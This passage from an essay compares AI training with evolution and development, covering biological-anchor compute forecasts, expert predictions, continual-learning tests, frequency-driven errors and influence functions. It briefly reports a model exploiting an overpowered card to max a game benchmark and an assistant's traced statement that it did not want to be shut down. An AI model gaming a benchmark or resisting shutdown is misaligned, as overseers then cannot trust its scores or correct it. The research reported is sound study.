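| New options separate what the learner wants from what the reward was for | Holds (contraception) | Holds (video games, appetite drugs) |
| Developers cannot foresee the goals in detail | Holds | Holds, though they control the rewards and much of the data |
| The gap will be as wide as the one between people and genetic fitness | One example in favour | No support from childhood |

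Without the evolutionary comparison, there is still reason to expect unintended goals, but the main reason to expect them to be almost unrelated to the training is gone. How far the goals stray from the intended ones would then depend on the rewards, the data and how long the system learns without correction. Pope's point about supervision is strongest when developers can examine a model after each stage of training. It is weaker when a system learns on the job for months, because its developers are then more like Byrnes's designer, who had stopped watching.

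## Predicting what a model will learn

If AI training resembles something in biology, that should help people predict what AI systems will do. Several people have made predictions from the analogy, or alongside it, that are specific enough to check.

### Computing budgets from biology

The most detailed attempt is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), by a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. It estimates how many arithmetic operations it would take, with the algorithms of 2020, to train transformative AI, which would raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Each "anchor" is a biological quantity that the amount of computation used in training might resemble.

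The lifetime anchor treats training as growing up. Cotra assumed that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to become fully productive:

10¹⁵ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

That was only ten times as much computation as AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, had used. Cotra raised the figure about a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily", because networks need far more experience than people do. GPT-3's training was equivalent to 100 human lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar's to 10,000 lifetimes of play. She then gave less probability to amounts of computation that companies could already afford, since somebody would probably have built the system already if those amounts were enough. This brought the median to 10²⁸.

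The evolution anchor assumes that training has to repeat evolution's search. Most animals have had tiny nervous systems, so Cotra used a nematode worm as the average ancestor:

10²¹ animals alive at once × 10⁴ operations a second × 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons = 10⁴¹ operations

On this scale, AlphaStar's whole training amounts to about a hundredth of a second of evolution, so it should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. Cotra took this as a sign that engineers can do much better than evolution, and gave a 90% chance that 10⁴¹ operations or fewer would be enough.

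The genome anchor is less direct. It assumes a model with as many weights as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, that runs on ten times the computation of a brain. What the model has to acquire is an ability evolution selected for, such as learning new skills quickly. Evolution tested that ability over whole lives, so each training example lasts about five years, or 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds. The number of examples grows with the number of weights, and Cotra's median implies roughly 1.8 billion of them:

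10¹⁶ operations a second × 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds × 1.8 × 10⁹ examples ≈ 3 × 10³³ operations

Cotra doubted that anyone could soon design such a network, because each weight would have to take part in millions of operations at every step, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks. A mouse's genome is also about as large as a person's, so by the same reasoning, a mouse-sized model that learns new video games as people do should have cost about $2.25 million to train, but nobody had made one.

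Three more anchors combine the brain's computing power with the number of weights an ordinary network with that much power would have. They differ in how long each training example lasts.

| Anchor | Median estimate, in operations | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, examples of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, examples of hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
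| Neural network, examples of months to years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for amounts larger than any of the anchors give. The estimated amount differs by a factor of ten trillion depending on whether training is treated as more like childhood or more like evolution.

### What happened to the forecast

The anchors, combined with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic improvements, gave a median date in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that date about twenty years too late and attributes most of the error to one number.

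The number is the rate at which better algorithms reduce the computation a task needs. Cotra relied mainly on one study, which found that the computation required to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. That is about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, around 1.3-fold, and wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. The actual rate for leading AI systems was about threefold. Real computing power grew too, and together they multiplied "effective compute" by 10.7 a year, compared with a forecast of 3.6. (John Crox made the comparison in 2025, with data from the research group Epoch AI.)

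It's easy to see how much this matters. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train, so an anchor of 10³⁵ is twelve factors of ten away. At constant growth, the time to get there is

12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years, or 12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years

At the faster rate, a tenfold error in an anchor moves the date by only a year. Astral Codex Ten reports that using only the anchor based on the human brain, with training examples that last hours to days, would barely change the model's estimates, because the high and low anchors cancel out. The post leaves open whether that was good design or luck.

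So the forecast's failure is weak evidence about the biology, and so far only the lifetime anchor has been even roughly tested. Five years of growth at 10.7-fold a year takes training compute from 10²³ to 1.4 × 10²⁸, so by 2025 the largest training runs had about reached that anchor's median, but the world economy was not growing at 30% a year. This counts somewhat against the lifetime anchor, though the median marked only a 50% chance, and a new technology takes time to affect growth. At 10.7-fold a year, the largest runs are still two or three years from the nearest of the other anchors.

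Cotra's framework also implied that the models of 2020 should be less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. She found this "not obviously inconsistent" with what people observed. GPT-3 could write a passable essay but could not navigate or forage as a bee does, so it is hard to think of an observation that would have been inconsistent with this ranking.

### Three people's forecasts about abilities

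Amodei, Karpathy and Sutton have all compared training with how animals or people learn, and all three made forecasts in 2025 or 2026.

Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that models' need for so much data is a real puzzle but "probably doesn't matter". A model that has learned a skill keeps it, and he expected broad training to produce skills that nobody trained for. He thought models would be able to do all of a software engineer's current job within one or two years. He gave a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and roughly even odds of one within one to three years.

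The evidence is clearest in programming, and some of the best comes from Karpathy, who had been more pessimistic. In October 2025 he told Patel that agents were about a decade away from being able to work like an employee or an intern, because they were not intelligent enough, could not use a computer properly and did not remember what people told them. That autumn he also called coding agents "net unhelpful" on nanochat, one of his own projects, according to the programmer Willison (2026). In a February 2026 post that Willison quotes, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". By March, Fortune (2026) reports, he had gone from writing 80% of his code himself to writing almost none. Agents now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

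As Amodei expected, models have become very good programmers despite their poor data efficiency. Programming is a favourable case because there is a huge amount of public code to learn from and tests can show whether a program works. The rest of Amodei's dates have not yet passed.

Karpathy's forecast of a decade was too long, at least for coding agents, but his description of pretraining as "crappy evolution" shouldn't be blamed for that. He told Patel that the figure came from intuition, after about fifteen years of watching how people's predictions about AI turned out. He did conclude from the comparison that an agent needs a pretrained model to start from, and this has held up well. Amodei also places pretraining partway towards evolution, but his timelines were several times shorter than Karpathy's, so the comparison evidently does not determine a date.

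Sutton's forecast followed more directly from his view of learning. He told Patel in September 2025 that a language model is the wrong starting point for learning from experience. He argued that a model that imitates people has no goal, so nothing makes its statements right or wrong. Prior knowledge is a hint about the truth, so in his view the term makes no sense for a model with no standard of truth. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. But developers made the coding agents by adding reinforcement learning to language models, so that starting point works where a test can determine success. Sutton had already distinguished mathematics, which he regarded as calculation, from learning how the world behaves, and he might class some programming as calculation too.

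Sutton's later argument, in the conversation with Sequoia Capital, is harder to answer. He says the world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains so many other agents. Whatever a model learned in training will therefore be a poor approximation somewhere, and the model has to keep learning in the part of the world where it operates. He thinks artificial training data will not fix this, because a simulated world is small and people have to decide what goes into it.

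### Learning on the job

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Patel had made a related complaint in June 2025, calling the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that nobody would solve within a few years. He told Amodei that in his own work, models do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking good clips from a transcript, but he cannot coach them over months as he would an employee.

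Amodei answered that a model can read a million tokens at once, which would take a person days or weeks, and that programmers rarely complain about an agent being new to their code. Patel replied that code is unusual because so much of what a newcomer needs is written down in it. If that is right, agents should do best in jobs that leave a thorough written record and worst in jobs where people learn by talking to and watching each other. Amodei thought there was a good chance that continual learning would be solved in a year or two. He also thought companies could get most of the value without it.

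Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reports a direct test in which models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complicated card-based game. They can take notes between games, and the game is obscure enough that they are unlikely to have memorized it in training, as Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains. The leading models showed no improvement over 30 games and scored far below expert players.

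In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the organizers then banned. Finding the card is impressive, but a high score doesn't show that a model improved with practice, because it could have found the trick in its first game.

By contrast, ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* found that agents' average performance in long runs on varied tasks rose along a smooth S-shaped curve against the logarithm of time, and that the speed of learning roughly doubled every three months across model generations. The two tests may measure different things. An agent that works on one problem for hours can improve its answer by trying many approaches, whereas the board game tests whether an agent plays its thirtieth game better because of the first twenty-nine.

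On this evidence, Sutton and Patel were right that language models lack something, and any squirrel has it. It is less clear whether the models need it to become far more useful, since they changed programming so much without it.

### Errors that follow from the training task

None of these forecasts is about a particular behaviour. A better way to predict one is to ask what task training rewarded and work out what habits a good solution to that task would have. Biologists reason similarly when they explain a moth's flight into a lamp by the conditions in which its navigation evolved.

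McCoy, Yao and colleagues ran the first large test of this method on language models in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). Autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it. A system trained to predict internet text should be influenced by how common things are in that text, even when a task has one correct answer that doesn't depend on frequency. So they predicted that accuracy would depend on how common the task is, how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text, and, to a lesser extent, how probable the question is. They then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

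One task was to decode a message in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 got 51% right when the decoded message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. It did better with a shift of 13 places, which people on the internet have long used to hide spoilers, than with rarely used shifts. It was also better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at an equally simple calculation with no such use.

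Bayes's rule can explain both this and emergent misalignment. Here the starting odds are how common one possible answer is as text compared with another, and the decoding is the new evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's imperfect decoding favours the right message over a wrong one by 20 to 1. If both are equally common as text, the right one has a probability of 20/21, or 95%. If the wrong one is a hundred times as common, the odds become 20 to 100, and the probability falls to 17%. A model that decoded perfectly would not need the frequencies, so the effect should shrink as models get better at decoding.

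The effect of answer probability shrank but did not disappear. When Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 write out its steps, its accuracy on shifted messages still ranged from 26% to 70%, depending on how probable the answer was. Later in 2024, McCoy and colleagues tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy ranged from 47% on the least probable messages to 92% on the most probable, and it tended to write more tokens when the answer was improbable. It handled rare versions of most tasks almost as well as common ones, but did worse on the rare versions when the problems were harder.

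This is a good record for a method that needs only a description of the training. The method also fits o1, because reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, which should weaken the habits of text prediction without necessarily removing them. o1 is old, and current models probably get most of these puzzles right, so finding the effect today would require harder puzzles or counting tokens instead of errors.

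The method predicts the direction of an error better than its size. Nobody could have derived the figures of 51% and 13% just from knowing that GPT-4 had learned to predict text.

### Drawing a norm of reaction for a training recipe

To predict how often a model will do something, one can copy the experiment with *Achillea* plants. The training recipe takes the place of the genotype. It includes the architecture, the learning-rate schedule, the amount of text per weight and the fine-tuning procedure. Different mixtures of data take the place of elevations. Repeating the training with different seeds shows how much the model's behavior varies by chance.

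Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model will agree with a user who states a wrong answer. The developer suspects that text from internet forums makes such agreement more common, and trains models of three sizes on three data mixtures, with five seeds for each combination. The table gives the average share of wrong statements that the models agree with. All the numbers are invented.

| Forum text in the data | 10 million weights | 100 million | 1 billion | Forecast for 10 billion |
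|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 22% | 24% | 26% |
| 20% | 30% | 34% | 38% | 42% |
| 40% | 40% | 46% | 52% | 58% |

Each column is a norm of reaction, and it gets steeper as the models grow. Going from no forum text to 40% adds 20 points in the smallest models and 28 in the largest that the developer has trained. One formula fits all nine averages, with *f* for the percentage of forum text and *k* for the number of tenfold increases in size:

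rate = 20 + 0.5*f* + (2 + 0.1*f*) × *k*

For 10 billion weights, *k* is 3, which gives the last column.

The developer can estimate the forecast's error from the spread between seeds. If single models differ from their average by about 3 points (one standard deviation), an average of five is uncertain by 3/√5, or 1.3 points. Extending a straight line one step beyond three evenly spaced points multiplies that uncertainty by about 1.5, giving 2.0 points. The large model will be a single run, which adds its own 3 points of random variation, so the total uncertainty is √(2.0² + 3²), or 3.6 points. With 40% forum text, the developer should expect a rate between about 51% and 65%.

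That range depends on the line staying straight, and it may well not. Small models may agree with a wrong statement because they haven't learned the right answer, while a model with 10 billion weights may have learned it and disagree. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 reversed a similar trend on a task called hindsight neglect, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was wise given its odds, ignoring how it turned out. Before GPT-4, larger models had been doing worse on the task than smaller ones.

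An average can also be far from every model's score. The 34% in the middle of the table might come from five models that all score near 34%, or from two at 70% and three at 10%. Zhao and colleagues found clusters of this kind when they trained networks that differed only in their seeds. If the scores cluster this way, the developer has measured how likely training is to produce each type of model, and a forecast of 42% for the large model would almost certainly be wrong. Plotting each seed separately would reveal the clusters.

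Developers also tend to change the training recipe as they scale up. If only the large model goes through a long stage of reinforcement learning, the small models have a different genotype, and their norm of reaction may not apply to the large one. It also may not hold for data outside the tested range, just as a botanist who had measured the *Achillea* plants only at the bottom of the mountain could not have predicted their ranking higher up.

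Biology contributes the design of the experiment here, which is to vary the environment, repeat each condition, and avoid assuming that the best recipe for one mixture is the best for another. The 58% comes entirely from small language models, and nothing known about plants would improve it.

### Forecasts from models themselves

For a model's average loss, developers have a much better predictor than any biological number. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many small training runs, that give the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a well-known one in 2022, with *N* for the number of weights and *D* for the number of tokens:

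loss = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens of training. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.99. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes a similar amount of computation, it gives about 1.94. Hoffmann and colleagues trained that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test. Cotra's anchors could not have separated the two, because they depend on total computation. (Other researchers later found errors in the fitted numbers, but the advice to use smaller models and more data held up.)

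OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation, and its success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. The GPT-4 Technical Report also shows that GPT-4 reversed the trend on the hindsight-neglect task, where larger models had done worse. A developer can therefore predict the loss very accurately and still be surprised by what the model does.

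To explain a particular behaviour, researchers can trace it to training data. The simplest version follows from the gradient step. Training on a document moves the weights by −α times the document's gradient, where α is the learning rate, so the loss on some answer of interest changes by about

change in the answer's loss ≈ −α × (answer's gradient · document's gradient)

The dot means multiplying the gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. Suppose a model has only two weights, with gradients of (2, 1) for the answer and (3, −1) for the document. The sum is 6 − 1 = 5, so with α at 0.01 the document lowers the answer's loss by 0.05, which makes the answer more likely. Influence functions refine this estimate by accounting for the curvature of the loss.

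In 2023 Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights. One answer they traced to training data was an AI assistant's statement that it did not want to be shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages mostly just shared phrases with the answer. In the largest model they shared its themes, such as survival and machines with human feelings. Two models can therefore give the same answer for different reasons, so extrapolating from the small one to the large one may mislead a developer. Tracing the data can reveal this difference, which a developer would miss by measuring only how often each model gives the answer.

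These estimates are approximate, and they need a trained model to start from. The most reliable check is to remove the suspected documents and train again, as Tice and colleagues did with text about AI. In 2022, Ilyas and colleagues applied this idea on a much larger scale, training hundreds of thousands of small image classifiers on random subsets of one image collection. They then fitted a formula that predicts a classifier's output on a given image from the list of images it trained on. The formula worked well on new subsets. In effect, they had measured a norm of reaction across hundreds of thousands of environments. Doing the same with a large language model would be too expensive, so developers still have to test small models and extrapolate.
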